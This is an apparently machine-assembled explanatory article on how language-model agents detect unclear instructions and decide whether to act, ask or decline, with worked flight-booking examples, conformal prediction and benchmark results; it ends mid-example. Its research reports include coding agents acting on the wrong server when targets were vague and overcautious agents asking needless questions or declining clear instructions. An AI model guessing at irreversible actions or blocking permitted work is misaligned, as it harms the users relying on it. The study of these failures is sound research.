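# How language-model agents ask clarifying questions about unclear instructions and user preferences

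## What is missing when an instruction is unclear

A language-model agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user through a series of actions, each chosen by a large language model. The model is trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Surrounding software turns some of that output into actions, such as searching the web, editing a file or making a payment, and feeds the results back so the model can choose the next step.

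Misreading a request can do more harm when an agent does it than when a chatbot does, because the agent may buy the wrong ticket or change the wrong server instead of just returning a useless paragraph. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that a premature action may be impossible to undo. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five widely deployed coding-agent set-ups, including Claude Code and Codex, on 69 families of server-maintenance tasks modelled on real incidents. When the instruction left the target vague, the agents often acted on the wrong one. Hints about how much damage a mistake could do changed their behaviour only a little.

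### Intent, ambiguity and underspecification

A user's *intent* is what they want from a request, including preferences they don't state. Someone who tells a colleague "grab me a coffee" may want a small one with oat milk from the place downstairs. A *preference* is anything that makes one result better than another for that person, such as the oat milk.

An instruction is *ambiguous* if it has two or more plausible readings that call for different results, as "call Sam" does when the user has two contacts named Sam. It is *underspecified* if it omits a detail the agent needs to do what the user wants, as "order a pizza" omits the topping. The two often overlap, since each way of filling in a missing detail gives another reading. Both also depend on context. "Call Sam" is clear enough if one of the Sams phoned a minute ago. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*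 (2026) counts a request as underspecified only when the request and its context together don't determine which actions the user wants.

*Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents* (Tanjim, In and colleagues, 2025), a survey, reduces the many existing schemes for classifying unclear requests to three kinds of ambiguity. Syntactic ambiguity lies in the grammar, as in "I saw the man with a telescope", where either person could have the telescope. Semantic ambiguity lies in the meaning of a word or phrase. Contextual ambiguity comes from missing circumstances, as when a user asks "How many do I have?" without saying of what. These kinds are not always easy to separate. The survey gives the example of a question about the "real name" of a character in a Spider-Man film, which one earlier scheme classifies as missing information and another as literal versus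 implied meaning. Contextual ambiguity probably matters most for agents, because a request can be grammatical and use only plain words without making clear what to do.

### Why people leave things out

Most omissions are sensible. Zhang and Choi (2023) point out in *Clarify When Necessary* that speakers leave out what they expect the listener to fill in from the situation. The listener usually can, since "She's from Boston" hardly ever means Boston, Georgia. Spelling everything out would also take too long. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) compare doing so to the Borges story in which cartographers draw a map as large as the empire, which makes it useless. Omissions cause trouble when they leave out something the listener needs to be told. If a user asks for a picture of a family at breakfast, the wood of the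 table is not usually worth mentioning, but it may be the main point if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

Users sometimes cannot say what they want because they do not know it yet or lack the vocabulary. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, which searches the literature and writes a report with citations. Where a researcher had reworded a query after seeing an answer, they compared the first version with the last. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version added information. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked the scope (a period, place or population), 37% a precise technical term and 33% a preference about the answer, with some lacking more than one. The sample gives a fair idea of what tends to be missing, but it is small and excludes every query that worked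 first time, so it cannot show what share of all requests are incomplete.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from queries in three benchmarks and ran three agents on the original and edited queries. In most comparisons, removing the scope or the technical terms led to reports that met significantly fewer of the original query's requirements. Removing the preferences usually did less harm. The citations stayed about as accurate. This failure is hard for a user to catch, since a report can be well sourced and still answer a different question.

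### Booking a flight to Berlin

For example, a user tells an agent, "Book me a flight to Berlin on Friday," and the agent finds three flights, A, B and C. The agent cannot tell from the request alone whether the user puts price first, must arrive by noon, or needs a refundable ticket.

The agent's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible intents. For example, a barista might be 80% sure that a regular wants the usual. In the formulas, θ (theta) stands for the intent, P(θ) for its probability, and U(x, θ) for the value of action x to a user with intent θ, on a scale where 1 is the best available result.

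| | Price first | Arrive by noon | Refundable | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability P(θ) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Flight A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Flight B | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.49 |
| Flight C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.57 |

The last column weights each value by the probability of the user who would receive it:

$$EU(x) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\,U(x,\theta)$$

For flight A this gives 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. For B it gives 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.49, and for C 0.25 + 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.57. So A is the best guess, but only just. If one percentage point of probability moves from the price-first user to the refundable one, C overtakes A, at 0.575 against 0.571. A is also riskier than C, because there is a 50% chance that A is worth 0.2 or less to the user, while C is worth at least 0.4 to every user.

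An agent that knew the user's type would book A for the first, B for the second and C for the third. Each would get a value of 1.0, so the average would also be 1.0. Without that knowledge the average is 0.58, so the missing information lowers the average by 0.42. This is the upper limit on the value of information, which is the average improvement an answer brings before subtracting the burden of asking.

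The probabilities are invented. A real agent would have to estimate them, perhaps from past bookings. Zhang and Choi warn that nobody can realistically collect the true distribution of intents behind a request, which shifts with time, place and person. A and C are so close here that even a small error in the estimate changes the choice.

### How an answer changes the belief

A *clarifying question* is a question to the user whose answer is meant to narrow down the intent. Suppose the agent asks whether the arrival time matters, and the user replies "the earlier the better". The reply does not prove that the user must be there by noon, since people with no deadline like to arrive early too. Bayes' rule gives the weight it deserves. For a question q and an answer a, the new belief is

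$$P(\theta \mid q,a) = \frac{P(a \mid q,\theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a \mid q,\theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

Here P(a | q, θ) is the chance that a user with intent θ would give answer a to question q. The agent multiplies each old probability by this chance, then divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose a user with a noon deadline would give this reply nine times in ten, and a user with either of the other intents would give it two times in ten.

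| | Price first | Arrive by noon | Refundable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Chance of this reply | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Belief after | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

One vague remark changes the belief enough that flight B, previously the worst option, now has the highest expected value, at 0.75, compared with 0.48 for C and 0.39 for A.

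*CLARINET* (2024), a system that asks questions to find the item a user is looking for, uses a small language model to fill the middle row. The model answers every question once for every candidate item, and the probabilities it gives to its answers become the values in the row. The update is therefore only as good as the model's predictions of how people reply.

*Entropy* measures in bits how spread out a belief is:

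$$H = -\sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\,\log_2 P(\theta)$$

Certainty has an entropy of zero, and a fair coin toss has one bit. Three equally likely intents have about 1.58 bits, the maximum for three. The flight agent's belief starts close to that maximum, at 1.49 bits, and drops to 1.22 after the reply. But entropy doesn't measure what is at stake. The starting belief would still have 1.49 bits if all three types of user wanted the same flight and there was nothing to ask about.

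### What the agent can do about it

The agent can guess and book flight A, or it can ask the user. It can also offer several answers by showing the three flights with their prices, arrival times and refund terms and letting the user pick. Or it can act and accept *correction*, which is what the user says after the agent gets it wrong, such as "No, I have to be there by noon." A correction reveals the user's intent as well as an answer would, but only after the agent has bought the ticket. Correcting a draft email afterward is fine, but if the ticket is nonrefundable, the user loses money.

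Tanjim and colleagues compare three ways for a system to handle an ambiguous question. It can silently rewrite the question into a clearer one, which doesn't interrupt the user, but a wrong guess spoils every later step. It can write a long answer that covers each reading, which is safer but can become tedious. Or it can ask, which carries the least risk of a wrong result but takes the user's time and patience. They conclude that an agent should choose among the three case by case. Their survey covers question answering, where a system rarely has anything to undo, so it doesn't include the option of letting the user correct a mistake afterwards. Long answers also suit information better than action. One reply can name the record scorers in both men's and women's football, but an agent shouldn't buy three tickets to cover three readings of a request.

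The agents that Wen and colleagues tested mostly guessed, without any sign of having noticed that information was missing. When an agent did notice, it usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking. In three of four conditions, runs with a stated assumption lost more quality than runs that showed no awareness of a problem. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may miss mainly the mild gaps, which are easy to fill by luck, and notice the serious ones, where an assumption is more likely to be wrong.

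An agent given an unclear instruction first has to detect that the instruction has more than one plausible reading. It then has to find out whether the doubt concerns the action or only the user's preferences, choose a question, and decide whether asking is worth the interruption and when to ask during a long task. It may also need to learn preferences that will apply to the next request. Developers have to train models to do these things and test how well they do them. Zhang and Choi divide the work more simply into when to ask, what to ask, and how to use the answer.

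Training and testing both need somebody to answer the questions, and paying people to hold thousands of conversations is expensive. Researchers therefore often use a *simulated user*, a program that answers in a person's place. It is usually a language model given a goal that the assistant can't see. In the work of Pranav M R and colleagues, the simulated user has a complete description of the desired image, and the assistant sees only part of it. The simulated user is told to answer the assistant's questions and volunteer nothing more. Real people do volunteer information, so a rule like this may make questions look more necessary than they are.

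### From search engines to agents

Clarifying questions have a long history in search. Croft and Thompson built a system in 1987 that acted as an expert go-between for a person searching a collection, and later dialogue systems tried to turn requests for flight and train times into database queries. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, trained a neural network to rank candidate questions by how useful the likely answer would be. They used about 77,000 posts from the StackExchange help forums, each with a question that a reader had asked in reply. To someone struggling with Ubuntu settings, "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking whether they run one exact version is a poor one, because a "no" would rule out only that version. Aliannejadi and Crestani (2019), in *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, studied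 web search, where two people can type "dinosaur" and want quite different things. They found that asking one question, if chosen with hindsight as the best available, more than doubled how often the first result was relevant. In question answering, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, found that over half the questions in a standard test set were ambiguous, and set systems the task of finding every plausible answer. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) later proposed asking the user instead.

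All these systems needed purpose-built models or datasets. General language models could in principle ask clarifying questions without them, but the early ones seldom did. When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT, it listed as a limitation that the model usually guessed what an ambiguous query meant when it should have asked. *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) showed that models failed to ask not only because they lacked the ability. The researchers made trivia questions vague, for instance by replacing a name with "she", and gave a GPT-3 model a few labelled examples. The model could then tell vague questions from clear ones, and a further prompt got it to ask a sensible question, which improved its answers. They guessed that the training data contained few conversations with requests for clarification. Some agents now stop and ask without special prompting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving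 in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which Claude Code paused to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it.

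## Detecting that an instruction has several plausible readings

An agent has to infer the user's intent from the request, the context and what its language model predicts from them. If the user wants to book a flight and those predictions all lead to the same flight, the agent can probably book it, but if they lead to different flights, the request may have several plausible readings. A developer can check for this by asking the model directly whether the request is ambiguous, sampling its output repeatedly and measuring how much it varies, or comparing its probabilities with its record on past tasks.

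### Asking the model directly

The check that takes the least computation is one extra prompt asking the model whether the request is ambiguous, yes or no. If the software can read the model's *token probabilities*, the chances it assigns to each possible next word or piece of a word, it can use the probability of "yes" as a graded score.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, tested this on questions that people had labelled ambiguous or clear. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random ambiguous question a higher score than a random clear one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. With Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the prompt got 0.52 and 0.50 on two sets of text questions, and 0.72 and 0.56 on two sets of questions about pictures. A smaller Qwen model got 0.36 on one of the picture sets,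 worse than guessing.

These models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest ones. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that other models often recognise ambiguity when asked about it but seldom ask the user to clarify. Even when a model correctly answers that an instruction is ambiguous, the agent still has to work out what the competing readings are.

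### Sampling readings and measuring the spread

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Semantic entropy, a method from the same research group as *CLAM*, samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups. Without the grouping, "the 9:40" and "the one at twenty to ten" would count as different answers even though they refer to the same flight.

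But a model's answers can differ for two reasons. The user's question may be ambiguous, or it may be clear but the model lacks the information to answer it. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. Asking the user helps only with aleatoric uncertainty.

Zhang and Choi tried to isolate it with Intent-Sim, which samples the user's possible replies instead of the model's answers:

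1. The model writes one clarifying question, always taking the most probable next word.
2. The same model plays the user and answers that question ten times, with some randomness.
3. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, compares the replies in pairs. If either reply implies the other, both go into the same group.
4. The share of replies in each group becomes the probability of that intent, and the software computes the entropy.

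Suppose the agent asks "What matters most to you?" about the Berlin flight. Five of the ten simulated replies mention price, three mention an arrival before noon, and two mention a refund. These shares match the agent's starting belief in the earlier example, so the entropy is again about 1.49 bits (0.500 from price, 0.521 from arrival time and 0.464 from the refund).

One of Zhang and Choi's examples has a more lopsided split. When simulated users asked how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, 80% meant awards won and 20% meant nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. With Intent-Sim, Zhang and Choi ranked requests by entropy and asked about the highest-ranked ones, up to a limited number of questions, rather than asking whenever entropy passed a fixed threshold.

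The result depends on the single question in step 1. If the model asks "Morning or evening?", the replies will reveal nothing about refunds. The grouping rule can also hide a disagreement. The reply "a refundable morning flight" implies both "a refundable flight" and "a morning flight", so it would merge two groups that should stay separate.

Ten samples also give a coarse measure, because ten replies can be divided into groups by size in only 42 ways. Many requests therefore get the same score, and Zhang and Choi attribute some of their weaker results to these ties. Even if the samples are drawn in proportion to what users mean, ten of them will miss a reading intended by one user in ten 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power).

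Intent-Sim was originally tested on GPT-3 and Llama 2 models, which are now outdated. Its AUROC for identifying requests that clarification would improve ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, compared with 0.37 to 0.55 for a yes/no prompt. The improvement was too small to make Intent-Sim reliable.

### What repeated samples miss

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, retested Intent-Sim and several similar detectors on models up to GPT-5.5. Most performed close to random guessing, partly because the researchers changed the definition of ambiguity. They count a question as ambiguous for a given model only if that model can give at least two of the correct answers. For example, "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has one answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film, but it isn't ambiguous for a model that can give only one of these answers.

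CircleClar asks the model six times to list every plausible answer. For each candidate answer, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to it, then answers that question ten times. CircleClar keeps the candidate if it is the most common answer and appears at least six times. The system abstains if no candidates remain, answers if one remains, and asks a clarifying question if two or more remain. With three candidates, this takes 39 model calls, not counting those that group the answers.

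CircleClar was the best detector overall, and its lead was clearest on 100 questions that the researchers had checked by hand. Some of the poor scores in this field may come from poor labels. For example, annotators of the original dataset marked "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" as ambiguous by adding different years to it.

The extra work helps less with stronger models. Tang and colleagues scored how well each method recovered the set of answers a model could give, with 100 meaning no errors or omissions. With GPT-5.4-mini, CircleClar scored 74 and a single request to list all the answers scored 59. With GPT-5.5, both scored about 69, and an older method that collects answers to several rewritten questions scored 78.

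The change of target is debatable for an agent. A confident answer about the 2016 film doesn't help a user who means the 1967 one, while a question would at least expose the misunderstanding. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings that a model can recognise but not answer.

Having a model paraphrase an ambiguous question before sampling answers can also hide the ambiguity, because the model has to interpret the question first and its paraphrase tends to contain only the interpretation it chose. Chen and colleagues therefore use small mechanical edits. Their software swaps in a dictionary synonym, changes "who" to "which person" or adds "Hey so" at the start, then pools the answers to all the versions and measures how much they disagree. This method achieved an average AUROC of about 0.64 for both the Qwen and the Gemma models, compared with less than 0.58 for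 the best alternative. In a test on pictures, AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.64 when a model did the paraphrasing.

On one set of picture questions, the method still missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions with Gemma 3. Nearly all the misses were questions that could refer to more than one thing in the picture, and often the model seemed to have chosen the most obvious object every time. The method can't distinguish a model that misreads a request the same way ten times from one that understands it. It also flagged 46 of 180 clear questions. Of these, 22 asked the model to count something, and the answers to these probably varied because the model counted badly.

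### Conformal prediction

Entropy can rank requests, but the agent also needs a cut-off to decide whether 0.72 bits justifies a question. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, derives one from the model's record on past tasks. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate, ε, and the method returns a *prediction set*, the candidate actions that stay plausible at that rate. If the set contains more than one action, the agent asks a question.

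*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to language-model planning in a system called KnowNo. The model writes up to four candidate actions, which the software labels A to D. KnowNo then prompts the model to choose the right one and uses the probability of each letter token as the probability of that action. This avoids scoring whole sentences, whose probabilities depend heavily on their length.

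To set the cut-off, the developer collects N past tasks whose right action is known. Each gets a score of one minus the probability that the model gave to the right action:

$$s_i = 1 - \hat{f}(x_i)_{y_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the task, $y_i$ the right action and $\hat{f}$ the model's probability. The score is near zero when the model was confident and right, and high when it gave the right action a low probability.

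Suppose the flight agent has nine such tasks, with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.55, 0.66 and 0.80, and the developer accepts a 20% error rate. The position of the score that sets the cut-off is

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The eighth score is 0.66. Call it $\hat{q}$. The agent keeps every action whose probability is at least one minus that score:

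$$C(x) = \{\, y : \hat{f}(x)_y \ge 1 - \hat{q} \,\}, \qquad 1 - \hat{q} = 0.34$$

For the new request the model gives flight A a probability of 0.48, B 0.35 and C 0.17. These numbers come straight from the model and need not match the belief in the earlier example. A and B clear the cut-off, so the agent asks the user to choose between them. (Two actions can also remain because either would do.)

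With a 30% error rate, the seventh score would set the cut-off at 0.45, and the agent would book A without asking. With 10%, the cut-off would be 0.20, and the agent would keep both A and B. With 5%, the cut-off would be the tenth score, which doesn't exist, so the agent would have to keep every option. A 5% error rate requires at least 19 past tasks.

The set does not show how bad a mistake would be. It excludes Flight C, although that flight was the safe compromise in the earlier table.

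### What the guarantee covers

The mathematical promise is

$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

The set contains the right action in at least 80% of cases if the past tasks and the new one come independently from the same distribution. The new task's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the nine old scores. In eight cases out of ten, it is no higher than the eighth-lowest old score, so the right action passes the cut-off.

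The robot can reach its target success rate even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a worse model leads to more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model, PaLM 2, with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the robot needed help in 86% of kitchen tasks instead of 67%. Its plans still succeeded 87% of the time, against a target of 85%.

To turn this into a guarantee that tasks will be completed, Ren and colleagues also assume that the user picks the right option whenever the agent offers it, and that the agent can carry out what the user picks. The guarantee does not account for real users misreading lists or changing their minds.

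The 80% is also an average over possible collections of past tasks. With only nine tasks in the collection, an agent's true rate will typically be about 12 percentage points from that average. With 400, the number Ren and colleagues used, it will be about two points away. They also adjusted the cut-off so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of possible collections.

The guarantee also averages over new tasks, including those where the agent asks, so it doesn't mean that the agent is 80% likely to be right when it doesn't ask. Suppose the agent asks in 75% of tasks and always offers the right option. The guarantee allows errors in 20% of all tasks, and these could all fall in the 25% where the agent acts without asking. It would then be wrong in four out of five of those.

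This guarantee no longer holds if the tasks change. An agent calibrated on weekend trips might use the 0.34 cut-off for business travel, where the right flight typically gets a probability of only 0.25. It would then usually discard the right flight, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

The right action may also be missing from the candidates. If the search never returned flight D, no cut-off can include it. KnowNo adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here", and if that choice stays in the set, the user can name the action. The guarantee then holds in theory, but the user has to supply the answer. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) found that a single model planning for a whole team of robots had more trouble writing valid options as the team grew, and plans often stopped at the "not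 listed" choice. They instead have each robot choose in turn from a fixed list of skills.

### The early robot experiments

KnowNo's tests used instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter held a metal bowl and a plastic one. The main comparison method, Simple Set, used the model's probabilities without adjusting them and added options until their combined probability reached the target. Overall, KnowNo reduced the help robots needed by 10 to 24%.

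Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a real robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated tastes. To make the guarantee cover a whole task of several steps, they scored each past task by the lowest probability the model had given to a right action at any step. The target was 75% success. KnowNo reached 74% and asked for help at 58% of steps, while Simple Set reached 72% and asked at 72% of steps. Without help, the robot succeeded 38% of the time. KnowNo asked at least one question in 92% of trials, which is more often than most people would accept at home.

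In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) aimed to reduce the unnecessary questions. They gave a model 400 tasks with the right options and had it explain in writing why those options were right. For a new task, their system adds the three most similar examples to the prompt and has the model reason about its options before the conformal step. The results below are for GPT-4 Turbo on household tasks with safety hazards, with a target of 85% for the conformal versions.

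| | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action in the set | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Asked for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Asked although the task was clear | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong when it did not ask | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |

The last row is an example of the averaging problem. KnowNo came within half a point of its target, but more than a third of the actions it took without asking for help were wrong.

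In the "direct" column, the model named the valid options after reading the examples, with no conformal step. It did better than the conformal version on every error measure but has no guarantee, which Liang and colleagues describe as a trade-off. The direct version's lead was measured on tasks much like its examples, so it may shrink on unfamiliar ones, but the conformal guarantee would not hold there either.

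Newer work extends the idea from fixed lists of actions to conversation and free text. *Conf-Gen* (2026) has a model rate how ambiguous a question is after each clarification, and sets a cut-off so that the chatbot has asked enough before answering in a chosen share of cases. Raising that share means asking more questions. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) builds sets of free-text answers by generating five clarified versions of a question and ten answers to each. How much the answers vary between versions, compared with how much they vary within each version, may hint at whether the question is ambiguous or the model lacks knowledge. The paper warns against using that ratio to decide whether to ask, partly because the weight in it can be unstable.

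### Acting, asking or declining

An agent that can only act or ask has no good response to an impossible or dangerous request. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, adds a third choice for robots, which is to decline. CATWAY estimates the probabilities that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. The operator sets the losses, and Derner's main tests used these:

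| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Decline | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the probabilities are 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. The expected loss is 0.15 × 5 + 0.04 × 3 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.07 for acting, 0.86 for asking and 3.65 for declining. The robot therefore asks, even though the instruction is probably clear.

These probabilities can be estimated by having the model classify the instruction ten times and counting the votes. The votes were unanimous on 74 to 98% of the calibration instructions, depending on the model and its settings, but a unanimous vote doesn't make the classification certain. The usual remedy is to add a small number ν to the count for each of the four conditions. If all ten votes are for "clear", its probability is then (10 + ν)/(10 + 4ν), and each of the others has probability ν/(10 + 4ν). With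 the losses above, the robot acts only if "clear" is more than 25 times as probable as each of the others, which requires ν to be below 5/12, or about 0.417.

For Gemma 4 without a reasoning step, the household calibration data gave a ν of 0.447. As a result, a robot relying on the vote alone asked about every clear instruction, even when the vote was unanimous. In two new settings, a factory cell and a delivery robot, all 42 of Gemma's unanimous "clear" votes were correct, so the questions asked in those cases were unnecessary. The average loss in these settings was 0.271, but it would have been 0.039 if ν had been 0.398.

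CATWAY avoids this problem by combining the vote with the language model's own graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A statistical model fitted to 432 labelled household instructions sets the weight of each. Derner then tested the statistical model, without refitting it, on held-out household instructions, the two new settings and TRUST-NAV, a smart-home navigation benchmark by other researchers. The figures are average losses over three small language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4, each with and without a reasoning step.

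| | Model calls | Household | New settings | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| CATWAY-Lite | 2 | 0.325 | 0.073 | 0.126 |
| Conformal rule on the vote | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Prompt that states the losses | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Plain prompt | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

CATWAY-Lite replaces the vote with a single response in which the model writes out its probabilities. The conformal rule applies KnowNo's procedure to the four conditions instead of candidate actions.

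Neither CATWAY nor the conformal rule carried out any of the 142 unsafe instructions. But CATWAY's caution also led it to act on fewer of the clear instructions in the household test, 72% against 92% for the plain prompt. Its advantage over the conformal rule disappeared outside the household setting.

The test was also favourable in some respects. Derner had seen test results before defining the set of candidate designs and the rule for choosing among them, though the choice itself used only calibration data. Many household items came from *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset that pairs ambiguous kitchen tasks with clear versions, but Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the items for the new settings. The experiment scored only decisions in text, and no robot carried them out.

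### Cost, access and calibration

A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if, for example, the things it rates 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Some of the methods need calibrated probabilities, some produce them, and some work without them.

| | Model calls per request | Needs token probabilities | Labelled tasks | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no prompt | 1 | Only for a graded score | None | An uncalibrated judgment |
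| Intent-Sim | 11, plus grouping | No | None | A ranking by entropy |
| CircleClar | 6, plus 11 per candidate and grouping | No | None | Answers the model can reproduce |
| KnowNo | 2 | Yes | 400 | A set that holds the right action at a chosen rate |
| Introspective Planning, conformal | 2, plus a lookup | Yes | 800 | The same, usually with a smaller set |
| CATWAY | 11 | No | 432 | Probabilities to weigh against losses |

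KnowNo takes little compute to run but needs token probabilities, which many commercial models no longer provide. Only one of the six configurations in Derner's test returned usable probabilities. Sampled votes can replace them, as in Derner's conformal rule, but this takes about five times as many calls. KnowNo also needs labelled tasks, though labelling them need not take long. Ren and colleagues labelled 400 single-step examples in about an hour and a half, but someone would have to repeat the labelling whenever the agent's work changed.

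For a team with no labelled data, a direct prompt is a better starting point than the results with older models suggest, provided that it specifies how serious each mistake would be. Outside the household setting, CATWAY used eleven times as many calls as that prompt, and its lead was statistically significant in only two of the six configurations (Claude Haiku and GPT-6 Luna without a reasoning step).

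## Separating doubt about the action from doubt about the preference

When the ambiguity score is high, the agent should ask the user, look something up or pick any option, depending on the cause of the ambiguity. The score alone is not enough to choose among these, as variations on the Berlin booking show.

Suppose four websites sell the same seat on the same flight for the same price, and the agent gives each a probability of 0.25. The entropy over its actions is two bits, the maximum for four options, but the agent has no reason to ask the user which one to use, because all four give the same result.

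Another agent assumes that everyone wants the lowest fare. It gives flight A a probability of 0.95 and flights B and C 0.025 each, so the entropy is only 0.34 bits. In the earlier example, half of users put something other than price first, so this agent would book the wrong flight about half the time.

The search might also find a fourth flight, D, which is the cheapest, arrives by noon and is refundable. The agent should book D even if it doesn't know which of these matters to the user, because D is the best flight for every type of user.

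Sometimes the user can't resolve the doubt. If the fares haven't loaded, the agent should look them up. If the user wants a refundable ticket for under €50 and no airline sells one, more questions about preferences won't help, and the agent has to propose a change to the request, such as a higher budget.

*Action ambiguity* is doubt about which action to take, shown by probability spread over several actions. *Preference ambiguity* is doubt about what the user values, whether or not resolving it would change the best action. Asking about preferences helps with the current booking only if different preferences would lead to different flights.

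### The shared-action test

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, turn this idea into a rule. Let Γ(θ) be the set of available actions that a user with intent θ would accept. The actions that every possible user would accept are

$$R = \bigcap_{\theta} \Gamma(\theta)$$

The agent then has three options:

- If R contains at least one action, the agent takes one of them.
- If R is empty but every possible user would accept something, the agent asks a question that separates the users.
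- If no available action meets the requirements, the agent proposes the cheapest change the user's rules permit, along with an action that the change makes possible.

If each type of user accepts only their best flight, the three sets of acceptable flights are {A}, {B} and {C}. No flight is in all three, so the agent asks. When flight D is added, all three sets become {D}, so the agent books it.

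The result depends on what counts as acceptable. If users would accept any flight worth at least 0.4 to them, the price-first user accepts A or C, the user with a noon deadline accepts B or C, and the user who needs a refund accepts only C. All three accept C, so the agent can now book it without asking. Li and colleagues mostly use a stricter standard, under which an acceptable action must be among the best available. They contrast it with minimax regret, which picks the action with the smallest worst-case shortfall. That rule would also choose C, which is worth at most 0.6 less than any user's best flight, compared with 0.8 for B and 0.9 for A.

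The test also doesn't account for probabilities, so a preference held by one user in a thousand can force a question even if the other 999 would be happy with the same flight. The test is most useful for identifying questions that cannot improve the result. Derner left kitchen tasks with interchangeable tableware out of the CATWAY tests for a similar reason, and *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) includes tasks in which the hidden fact doesn't change the best plan.

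An agent may need a fact that doesn't affect its choice. For example, Flight D may suit everyone, but the airline won't issue the ticket without the passenger's date of birth. *Receiver-Conditioned Clarification for Multi-Agent Food Assistance* (2026) accounts for this by comparing both which decisions each interpretation permits and what those decisions still require. When a constraint blocks a plan, the paper's planner asks the user to accept an alternative, because more facts may not remove the constraint.

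### Six versions of one apartment problem

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of matched pairs of tasks to test whether models can apply the rule. Both tasks in a pair have the same kind of gap, but only one requires the model to intervene by asking a question or proposing a change. In one example, four residents are choosing an apartment together. The table gives each resident's ranking, with 1 as the favourite.

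| Apartment | Residents' rankings | Worst rank | Sum of ranks | Rent | Commute (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3, 1, 3 | 3 | 10 | 9,500 | 36 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 4 | 10 | 10,000 | 39 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 4 | 12 | 10,000 | 18 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 4, 2 | 4 | 8 | 7,000 | 52 |

Suppose the group wants the apartment whose least happy resident is as happy as possible. This is apartment 1, which nobody ranks below third. Li and colleagues hide whether the first resident prefers apartment 3 or apartment 1. Apartment 1 wins either way, so the model should choose it without asking. In the matching task, they hide whether the same resident prefers apartment 1 or apartment 2. If the resident prefers apartment 2, apartment 1 drops to fourth for that resident and apartment 2 becomes the best choice, so the model has to ask. Both tasks hide the same amount of information, one comparison by one resident.

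In the next pair of examples, the model has the full rankings but hasn't been told how to combine them. If the possible rules are "lowest sum of ranks" and "most first places", both lead to apartment 4, so the model can act. If "best worst rank" is also possible, the model has to ask which rule applies, because that one leads to apartment 1. It can't choose apartment 4 on the grounds that two of the three rules lead there, since nobody has authorised it to decide by majority.

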